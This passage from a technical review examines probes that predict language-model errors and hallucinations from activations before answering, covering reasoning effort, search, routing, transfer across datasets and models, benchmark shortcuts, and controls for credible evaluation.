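Many current models reason at length or run several searches before they answer, so a chance mistake or discovery can change the outcome after a probe has scored the question. Most of the evidence on reasoning comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

### Reasoning effort and the fall in AUROC

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn. One of the models they studied was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The model answered each question five times, and the probe was trained to predict whether the most frequent answer was correct.

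The probe's average AUROC over three sets of mathematics questions was 0.78 at low effort, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. Meanwhile, the model's success rate on one of those sets, the competition problems in MATH, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. When Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the average at high effort was 0.76. They suggest that the activations still contain the signal when extended reasoning is on, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully use.

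The results look different when the question sets are considered separately. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The averages exclude AMC.

| Question set | Test questions | Success, low effort | Success, high effort | Linear probe, low | Linear probe, high | Non-linear probe, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
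| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the AUROC didn't fall. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two of the 30 questions wrong at high effort. Pairing each wrong answer with each of the 28 right ones gives 56 pairs, of which the linear probe ranked 21 correctly and the non-linear probe 48. The non-linear probe's whole advantage comes from AIME, since it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. The evidence that the signal has become non-linear therefore depends on two questions. The AMC figures can't test this, because the published values for the two kinds of probe are identical to three digits at every effort level, possibly through a copying error.

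The fall on AMC, from 0.79 to 0.69, is much better evidence of a real change, because the test set is large. One likely cause is a shortage of errors to learn from. The AMC probe had 640 training questions. If these were about as hard as the test questions, they included roughly 250 failures at low effort but only about 100 at high effort. MATH had 6,000 training questions, probably including nearly 500 failures even at high effort, and its AUROC held up.

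A classifier that used only the words of the question also got worse on AMC, from 0.69 to 0.63. A change in how the activations encode success can't explain this decline, because the classifier doesn't use them. The cause could be fewer wrong answers in the training data, errors that depend less on the question, or both.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The remaining errors also become less like human students' errors. AMC questions have difficulty scores based on the results of students who took the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict the share of a model's sampled answers that were correct.

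For GPT-OSS-20B, the Spearman correlation with human difficulty was 0.83 to 0.84 at every effort level. The correlation with the model's own success rate was lower, falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. But the model's success rate is harder to predict, because it comes from five samples and can take only six values, while the human scores come from large numbers of students. At high effort many questions must tie at five out of five, which limits how high the correlation can go.

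The correlation between the probe's estimates of difficulty for the model and human difficulty scores also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe still predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did at every effort level. An operator who labels questions as hard because people find them hard would therefore misjudge which questions are hard for a reasoning model, and more so as the model improves.

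The length of the reasoning isn't a safe substitute either, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found difficult, even when it solved them reliably.

### Programs that fail their tests

Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe to predict whether at least one of five programs written by a model would pass the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The AUROC was about 0.9 for two small coding models that solved around 15% of the tasks, and 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved almost 80%. For the small models, a classifier trained on the words of the task reached 0.84 to 0.86, so most of what the probe predicted could be predicted from the text.

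*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports a similar AUROC, 0.88, for a probe that predicted whether the first program Qwen3-4B wrote for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks was correct. Task length alone gave 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after a correction for length. But length is a weak baseline. The study didn't test a classifier based on the words of the task, although that kind of classifier did well on the same benchmark with other small models.

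Two features of the experiment probably made prediction easier. Qwen3-4B failed 266 tasks at the first attempt and fixed only 20 of them in up to four more attempts, even with the error messages in its prompt. Whether it failed depended mostly on the task, so each task's risk of failure was close to 0 or 1. The experiment also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks needed a longer program.

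### When a failure is settled

If reasoning decides the outcome, we should be able to find the point where a solution goes wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues looked for this point in 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026). They collected at least four solutions to each of about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They then cut each wrong solution at many points, including before its first step, and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight times and sometimes sixteen.

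For 56% of the 4B model's wrong solutions and 53% of the 8B model's, continuations almost never succeeded from any point, even from the question alone. For another 38% to 39%, continuations could succeed at first but almost never did after a certain point, typically about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the remaining 5% to 9%, continuations could still succeed up to the end.

A query-only predictor could in principle give the first group a risk close to 1, but for the others it can only estimate the odds. However, the first group may be too large. The original solutions could be about 16,000 tokens long, but the continuations were limited to 4,096, so some problems may have looked hopeless because they needed more tokens.

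Even finished reasoning is hard to judge. A probe on the activations across a whole solution had an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier using simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, had 0.77 to 0.78. No single probe was better at finding the step where a solution became hopeless than a rule based only on the solution's length.

### Reading correctness partway through

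Waiting until the model has done some of its reasoning can improve the prediction, but less than one might expect. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether step-by-step solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would be correct. Half of the solutions in each test were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before the first token, the probes were right 60% to 76% of the time.

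The probe's accuracy for Llama on olympiad problems was 76.4% before the solution began and 75.9% once it was complete. For Mistral on multiple-choice algebra, it rose from 64.7% to 80.2%. Afzal and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402, so many must have been cut off. A probe could predict those failures just by recognizing problems that need long solutions.

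Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a probe on a small model could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. The probe's calibration error was lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way to that answer.

These comparisons don't separate information about the reasoning from information about the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separated them by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A query-only predictor gives both answers the same score, so it would do no better than chance at telling which is right.

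The 2.6-billion-parameter model had to decide whether statements followed from given facts and rules. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model stated an answer, had an AUROC of 0.76 across questions, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of those tokens. On a second, harder set, simple features of the question combined with token probabilities did as well as the probe (both had an AUROC of 0.68). But when the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it gave the right one the better score 74% of the time.

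Some information about the outcome therefore appeared after the question ended. This information was also visible in the text, since a simple word-based classifier scored 75% on the same 48 tokens. In most pairs, the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one, and the probe succeeded almost entirely on those pairs. The result hasn't carried over to GSM8K, where the probe scored 53%, too close to chance to count as a success.

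### Sending questions to cheaper models

An imperfect score can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each question to one of five options: GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels and two 7B models. Each option had its own probe, and the system chose the one with the highest value of

estimated probability of success − λ × cost

where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH, one setting reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56. Always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% for $40.00, so the saving was about 70%.

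That comparison overstates the system's advantage, because high effort was poor value for money. Medium effort alone reached 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, so choosing between models added 0.7 percentage points for slightly more money. The system's stronger result was at λ = 0, where it reached 93.1%, higher than any single option, for $26.18. The probes had identified some questions on which another option was more likely to succeed than GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. With perfect knowledge of which options would succeed, the system could have reached 95.7% for $6.44.

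### A wrong calculation is not a fabricated fact

A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it. A model fails because it makes a slip or doesn't find a method, and more reasoning may fix that. But reasoning can't produce Adam Kalai's birthday if the model never learned the date. The two kinds of error also seem to differ inside a model, since a direction in the activations that predicts errors on trivia is poor at predicting errors on the math problems in GSM8K.

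The lower AUROC on AMC is therefore no evidence that reasoning makes fabricated facts harder to predict. If the model never learned the fact, its chance of answering correctly should be nearly fixed by the end of the question. Similarly, we can infer little about birthdays from an AUROC of 0.88 for code.

Reasoning can still affect factual answers. It may help a model combine facts, such as when asked about the mother of a film's director, and it may change whether the model answers at all. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, has a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at high effort than at medium effort. The mathematics and programming studies grade answers only as right or wrong, so they can't show changes in whether a model answers. Anyone who uses a probe to predict fabrication should at least retest it whenever the effort setting changes.

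### Models with search tools

Search changes which questions a model can answer. A question about an obscure person may become easy if one clear web page has the answer, but no amount of searching will answer a question that has no answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about unknown facts, had false premises or left out necessary information. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%.

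Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. Without it, the average drop is about 2.5 points. Search clearly reduced errors on answerable questions, but it barely changed how most of these models handled unanswerable ones. A predictor fitted without search would overestimate the risk on answerable questions and be roughly right about unanswerable ones. More reasoning also made little difference on unanswerable questions. o4-mini declined to answer 46.6% of them at low effort and 45.4% at high effort.

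Search can also make a model's confidence less useful. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared how confident different versions of a 3B model said they were on questions they all got wrong. On Natural Questions, average confidence was 0.88 without search and 0.95 after training to use search. On MATH-500 problems, a tool that runs code had the opposite effect, lowering confidence from 0.97 to 0.89. A program that crashes or prints an absurd number gives the model a reason to doubt its answer, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

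Neither study tried to predict errors from the question before the first search. Search-engine predictors applied to a model's own first query correlate only weakly with the quality of its final answer. The closest evidence comes from *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which used each question's estimated difficulty to train a search agent.

Training usually rewards such agents only for correct answers, so a guess costs nothing. The 7B agent trained this way declined just 1.2% of questions. Zhang and colleagues first ran an agent on every training question to estimate p, its chance of answering correctly. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a basic reward for declining of

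1 − p^γ

with p set to at least 0.05. At the best setting, γ = 0.2, declining pays better than trying when p is below about 25%. A further adjustment raised or lowered this reward during training if the agent declined too rarely or too often.

Wrong answers fell from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell only from 55 to 53. Giving the same reward of 0.2 for declining any question also cut wrong answers to about 27 per 100, but left only 49 correct. Accounting for each question's risk therefore seems to have preserved about four correct answers per 100, though the further adjustment may explain part of the difference. Estimating p required running the agent on the whole training set, and Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for an estimate that takes less computation and needs no sampling.

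## Reliability on new topics, tasks and models

Most of the scores so far come from tests that draw the training and test questions from the same dataset. A probe that has learned only the quirks of that dataset may score well on these tests but poorly when the topic, wording or model changes.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a very simple probe on new kinds of question. They ran six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions and recorded the activations at each question's last token in one layer. For each model, they averaged the vectors for the questions it answered correctly (μ_true) and for those it answered wrongly (μ_false), and used the difference as a direction:

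w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the vector for a new question, μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The 4 doesn't affect the score because the two averages differ only in their first number. A high score predicts a right answer, so a low one means high risk.

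The trivia questions came from TriviaQA. The researchers chose the layer using 10,000 of them, trained and tested on the rest, and applied the direction unchanged to five other sets. Three ask for facts in a fixed form: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won gold in an Olympic event. The other two are simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K word problems. The models always took the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't lower the best possible score.

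For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained an assessor on the same TriviaQA questions, using 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model computes from the text. They also asked each model to state its confidence. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Direction | Text-only assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same dataset) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
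| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The direction did better on cities than on the trivia questions used to find it. For the other five models, the assessor beat the direction on TriviaQA by about 0.05 but did worse than the direction on the other factual sets. The direction scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons across all six models and the three factual sets. The exception was medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it scored 0.586 against 0.622. This contradicts the paper's claim that the direction was the strongest method on medals for every model.

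A second assessor, which combines many decision trees, can fit the training questions more closely. It beat the direction on TriviaQA for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. On cities, medals and birth years, it did worse than the simpler assessor for every model, so testing on TriviaQA alone would have led to choosing the method that transfers worst.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own ability that the question text lacks. They are probably at least partly right, but the direction differs from the assessors in two ways. It uses activations rather than text embeddings, and it is a much simpler classifier, with little freedom to fit the peculiarities of TriviaQA. The more flexible assessor transferred worse than the simpler one, so some of the direction's advantage may come from its simplicity. Computing a difference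 of averages on the text embeddings would have separated the two explanations.

### What the direction picks up

All the questions about cities are identical except for the name, so any difference in their scores must come from the name. The direction may largely measure how familiar the subject is. With Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model dated his birth ten years too late. The study has no popularity baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.88 for cities a simple count could match.

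The labels also make the task easier. Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. These replies had the lowest scores, well below those of most false answers. Part of the AUROC therefore comes from predicting abstentions, and the AUROC for fabrications alone is probably lower.

A probe can rank questions well on a new dataset even when its old threshold no longer works. For Ministral 8B, the direction fitted to TriviaQA ranked city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy with the TriviaQA threshold was 50%, which appears to be chance level. A direction and threshold fitted to city questions reached 77% accuracy.

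On GSM8K, the direction did little better than chance for every model, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. Directions trained on GSM8K classified about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so the activations contain some information about these errors, but along a different direction. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which suggests that the prompts left them little room to work through them. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a model reasons at length.

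### Four sets of short questions

The January 2026 paper *DRIFT* tested a much larger detector, a small neural network with millions of weights that uses the activations at every token of the question. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, its question-only AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.87 across three models and four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro. Adding the activations of the answer raised every score by 0.01 to 0.07. The paper reports the score from the best layer for each combination of model and dataset, which slightly inflates all these results.

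The transfer test used only Qwen2.5-7B and a single fixed layer. The researchers trained the question-only detector on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88, close to the 0.82 to 0.87 for the same model when the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset. Training on all four datasets together also gave stable results, but this doesn't test transfer because the training data included questions from the test dataset.

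The evidence in *DRIFT* supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that one detector could serve diverse queries without retraining. All four datasets consist of short questions with a fixed answer, and both NQ-Open and WebQuestions are based on what people type into Google. The study also doesn't test a simpler classifier that uses only the question text, so it can't show how much of the transferable signal that classifier would have found.

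### When the type of task gives the answer away

A detector can also score well on a test that mixes tasks without detecting anything about individual answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this in RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from supplied material. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, summarizing, and writing text from structured data (JSON). The leading detector, ReDeEP, reads both the prompt and the answer, and measures how much the model draws on the supplied material and how much on what it learned in training.

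For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on the three tasks combined, but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. The combined figure is higher than all three because the tasks have very different base rates. In the test set, which has equal numbers of examples from each task, annotators found hallucinations in 82% of the texts written from structured data, 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

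Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that flags every structured-data response and nothing else. The rule catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 12% of the good ones. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares:

0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

So guessing from the task alone nearly matched the leading detector. Two other methods that use activations, SAPLMA and a semantic entropy probe, scored 0.70 and 0.71.

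This shortcut is available before the model answers. A linear probe on Llama 2's activations identified the structured-data prompts perfectly, so a question probe trained on mixed tasks could learn the same shortcut. It is useful to a service that always gets the same mix of requests, because the structured-data requests are riskier than the others. But it doesn't identify which of them will fail, and it is useless to a service that handles only one task.

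Pooling tasks inflates some scores more than others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used a separate model to read RAGTruth responses and applied a probe to that model's activations. The AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged over the tasks, a difference of only 0.035.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested transfer. Detectors trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on the reading test SQuAD, where 0.5 is chance, and those trained on one RAGTruth task had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.65 on another. The detectors generalized poorly, as the paper's title says, but they were weak even before transfer. In the comparison between tasks, logistic regression reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on. The experiment is only indirect evidence about probes that use the question alone to predict errors in recalled facts, because all the methods also used the answer and most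 of the errors were conflicts with supplied material.

### When the prompt contains the answer

*PARALLAX* looked for a different shortcut. It tested 22 detection methods, all of which use the answer, on six datasets. For four of the datasets, the standard procedure puts both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. The detector can then succeed by comparing texts, regardless of the model's knowledge.

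To measure this, the study computed how similar each answer's word frequencies are to those of the reference answer. This control uses no activations, yet it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four datasets, compared with 0.96 for a probe introduced in the same paper. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

The two datasets without answers in the prompt gave mixed results. On HaluBench, the best-established probe, SAPLMA, reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.77 for the text control. On RAGTruth, nearly every method scored close to chance. The paper's summary gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all the methods, but its results table also includes a 0.39 and a 0.78, the latter from a method that compares ten sampled answers.

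Transfer between the datasets was poor. *PARALLAX* trained its probe on each of the six and tested it on the other five, and only two of the 30 AUROCs were above 0.60. The paper argues that probes transfer between datasets built in the same way. But its example is transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench (AUROC 0.73), which were built in different ways, so some other similarity must be responsible.

A question-only probe avoids this leak as long as the prompt contains no candidate answers. It has a similar problem when a question's text reveals how difficult the question is. Training an assessor on the same questions controls for this.

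### Removing shortcuts before training

If shortcuts cause the failures, removing them should improve transfer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small models. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. For example, "False" is appropriate if the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

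The researchers balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so that each kind of answer is followed equally often by an appropriate and an inappropriate word. Knowing that a question is hard, or that long answers tend to be wrong, therefore doesn't help by itself. They trained these probes on TriviaQA and compared them with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs on two datasets that neither kind of probe was trained on.

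| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The balanced probes did better in five of six cases. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if those probes relied on shortcuts specific to that dataset.

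This explanation is uncertain, though, because the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens. Balancing also doesn't stop a non-linear probe from combining a shortcut, such as answer length, with the added word. Such a probe could learn that after a long answer, "True" is usually inappropriate and "False" is usually appropriate. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It matters because their best probes were non-linear, and linear ones did worse in five of the six tests.

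This method can't be used for query-only prediction, because the balancing deliberately makes the question uninformative and a query-only predictor has no other input. A partial substitute would be to balance right and wrong answers within each topic and format, so that recognizing the topic no longer helps.

### Is the boundary between tasks?

Results for question-only probes suggest that they transfer from one set of short factual questions to another, but not to a different task. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* They trained linear probes on nine sets of medical questions and five reading tests with a passage in the prompt, keeping the model (Gemma 3 4B), the layer and the token fixed.

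| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | cities, medals, birth years | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | one of four question sets | the other three | 0.82 to 0.87 | mostly 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | one reading test | another reading test | 0.76 | 0.71 |
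| Gemma 3 4B | one medical set | another medical set | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | medical or reading | the other task | not applicable | 0.49 to 0.50 |

The last row supports the explanation, since the probes lost all their predictive power between the tasks. But the medical and reading data also differ in topic, answer format and grading. A model graded the open-ended medical answers, while software compared the words of the short reading answers with a reference.

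Two results don't fit this pattern. In the medical row, the probes fell almost to chance even though they stayed within one task and one subject area. Individual results ranged from 0.38, for a probe moved from exam-style questions to a telemedicine site, to 0.81, for one moved from US health agency pages to a set of African clinical questions. In the trivia study, the TriviaQA direction predicted errors on simple sums with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 in all six models, even though sums are not factual recall.

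Detectors that read the answer also do not always perform worse on a new task than on a new dataset for the same task. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes under increasingly large shifts between training and test data. They scored each probe by how much the remaining answers improve when a system rejects the riskiest ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's short answers, SAPLMA scored 0.63 without any shift and 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets. After training on only one other dataset, it scored 0.26 if that dataset had the same task and 0.32 if it had a different one. Variety in the training data mattered more here than keeping the same task.

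In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The linear probe also transferred to mathematics, where it separated Llama 3.3 70B's correct solutions from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.86. That is much higher than the 0.50 on GSM8K, but this probe reads the whole solution, including any signs of uncertainty, and not just the query.

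A more likely explanation is that probes transfer between short factual questions by detecting whether the model recognizes the subject. Answering questions about cities, athletes and authors depends on knowing a name, while solving a GSM8K word problem or responding to a patient's description of a rash does not. This would explain most of the results in the table, though not those for sums. It would also mean that on new topics the probes still miss associated hallucinations, in which a model recalls something false about a familiar subject. Testing this would require comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects in each new dataset.

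### Why the signal changes

Activations still contain information about errors when the dataset changes. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they trained a new one for each dataset. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed, so a probe trained on an earlier dataset relied on the wrong pattern.

Jafar and colleagues saw this in individual activation values. They picked the 250 of the model's 2,560 values that seemed to separate right from wrong answers most consistently across eight medical datasets. Only about 11% of these differed in the same direction in all eight. The rest were higher before errors in some datasets and lower in others.

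*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the directions for different subject areas were at right angles, so a score along one carries no information about another. A direction learned from prepared pairs of true and false text reached an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs but only 0.477, about chance, on text the model wrote itself. Prepared examples are much easier to collect than a model's own mistakes, but here the probe trained on them did not learn to detect those mistakes.

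### Training for transfer

Training on more varied data is the most dependable way so far to improve performance on new data. When Jafar and colleagues trained probes on eight medical datasets and tested them on the ninth, the average AUROC was 0.627, compared with 0.558 after training on only one. That is nearly as high as the 0.637 for probes trained on questions from the test dataset itself.

Shrinking the probe to 250 activation values, chosen by the consistency measure, raised the average further, to 0.689. However, 250 values chosen at random gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit rather than from choosing the values well. The reading tests showed the same pattern, with 0.763 for all the values, 0.788 for a random 250 and 0.807 for the best selection.

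Other studies disagree about how simple a probe should be. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that higher-capacity probes didn't consistently transfer better, while Bhandari and colleagues got their best transfer from non-linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues' training sets had at least 643,000 examples, which may be enough for a flexible probe to transfer well. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reduced the activations to one number per layer, which describes how much the layer's update follows the attention pattern. Their detector uses the answer, and its performance dropped less on new datasets than that of the two other probes they tested.

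A system can also adjust a probe using new questions without grading any answers. Jafar and colleagues rescaled the training activations so that their spread and correlations matched those of about 100 questions from the new dataset. For one probe, this raised the AUROC on medical questions from 0.657 to 0.691, but it slightly lowered another measure of ranking quality and made predictions worse on the reading tests. Without graded answers from the new setting, a developer can't tell whether the adjustment will help.

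### New wording

Rephrasing a question can change both the model's answer and the activations that a probe uses. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the difference between a model's internal representations of true and false statements shrinks when the statements' presentation changes superficially. This held across several kinds of probe, model and dataset, even for models that usually answered correctly. In an extreme case from 2024, recounted by Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences.

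These experiments used complete statements, so they don't show how much a typing error or unusual phrasing would worsen a question probe's performance. They still give reason for concern, because benchmark questions are tidier than real ones. The effect of wording is easy to check in principle, by paraphrasing each test question several ways, having the model answer every version, and seeing whether the probe's scores follow the changes in error rate or vary regardless of them.

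In the survey of GPT-4o, the effects of the main wording features held up better across datasets, but they were weak to begin with.

### Facts that change

New questions arise as time passes, and the signals handle some very differently from others. Suppose a country elects a politician who was almost unknown when the model's training ended. A question about the politician's birthplace contains an unfamiliar name, so a mention count or a probe will probably flag it.

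A predictor that uses only the query's wording, the familiarity of the names in it, and the model's weights or activations can't detect that the correct answer has changed. If an election replaces a country's leader, all of these stay the same for an identical question about who leads the country, so the predictor gives the same score as before. Handling such changes requires something beyond these signals, such as a rule that sends questions about current office-holders, prices or records to a search engine.

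There is little direct evidence on how quickly probes become outdated. The test with BBC headlines, for instance, did not include old questions whose answers had changed.

### Carrying a predictor to another model

Some detectors work on text from models they were not trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and tested it on the other models' answers, where the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Larger models' probes did better on all the models' answers. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. The detector also worked on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

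We shouldn't expect the same of query-only predictors. A label on a piece of text stays valid when another model reads that text, because an invented citation, for example, is false whoever wrote it. But a query-only predictor has to predict whether a particular model will get a question wrong, and the correct label for the same question can differ from model to model.

Obeso's experiment also ran every text through the model that the probe was built on, so it did not test whether a probe's weights work on another model. *Grounding Probes* did not test this either, but predicts that it would fail because the numbers in different models' activations have no common meaning.

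A probe's failure is harder to notice on a new version of the same model than on an unrelated model. If the new version's vectors have the same length, the old probe will run without an error message and produce plausible scores. In Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment, the probe's scores hardly changed when the model's accuracy fell.

The next table lists the work that a change of model requires for each kind of signal.

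| Signal | What can stay | What must be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Mention counts | the entity-linking software, and usually the counts | the conversion from counts to error risk; the counts too if the training text has changed a lot |
| Wording features | the feature labels, if an independent model assigned them | the weight of each feature |
| Assessor | the question embeddings | the labels and the classifier |
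| Probe on activations | the questions and the answer key | the activations, the labels, the choice of layer, the probe and the threshold |

Counts of how often a subject appears in web text carry over best to a new model, because a poet who is obscure in one collection of text is usually obscure in the next. The formula that converts those counts to risk does not carry over, since it depends on how much the new model has memorized and how readily it guesses. Feature weights vary between models for the same reason. A change in reasoning effort alone can be enough to require a new fit.

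Every row of the table requires graded answers from the new model, though the number may be small. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust performance from as few as 160 TriviaQA questions, and with 2,560 they matched the performance of their full training set of about 48,500. But they had chosen datasets on which the models got a fair share of questions wrong. The less often a model fabricates, the more graded answers are needed to build a predictor for it. If a model fabricates answers to two questions in 100, a sample of 160 will contain about three fabrications, and collecting 80 would take around 4,000 questions.

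An operator can also keep the old model running and use its activations to predict the new model's errors, much as Ji and colleagues did with Mistral and Llama 2. The operator still has to grade the new model's answers to get labels for the probe, but this method works even when the new model's activations are hidden.

### Controls for a credible test

Tests of robustness are themselves uneven. In their survey of earlier work, Stacey and colleagues found that no two papers used the same combination of new datasets. More than half examined only one type of shift, 61% left out strong trained baselines, and 46% left out strong untrained ones. The failures above suggest what a test of a query-only predictor should include:

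1. At least one new topic and one new task, with the layer, settings and threshold fixed beforehand. A probe trained on the new dataset should run alongside. On one medical forum, even a probe trained on the forum's own questions had an AUROC of only 0.42, so a transferred probe's failure there shows little about transfer.
2. Separate results for each task, topic and format, next to a rule that guesses from the task alone. Without them, differences in base rate can pass for detection.
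3. An assessor trained on the same questions with the same type of classifier. If the questions name a subject, the test also needs a popularity count, since a probe that merely matches the count isn't worth the trouble of extracting activations.
4. A random selection of the same size whenever a method claims to have found the important activations.
5. A search for duplicates. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-identical pairs of questions in two medical exam sets with different names, some of them split between training and test data.
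6. Separate labels for false answers and abstentions, and a prompt without candidate answers.
7. Enough errors to measure. Two of the medical test sets contained eight wrong answers each, so a single one determines an eighth of the AUROC. An interval makes this visible, where an average over datasets hides it.
8. Calibration at the new base rate. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a fine-tuned detector flagged far too much on question sets with few hallucinations, because it reproduced the rate in its training data. AUROC can't reveal this.

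## From a risk score to a decision

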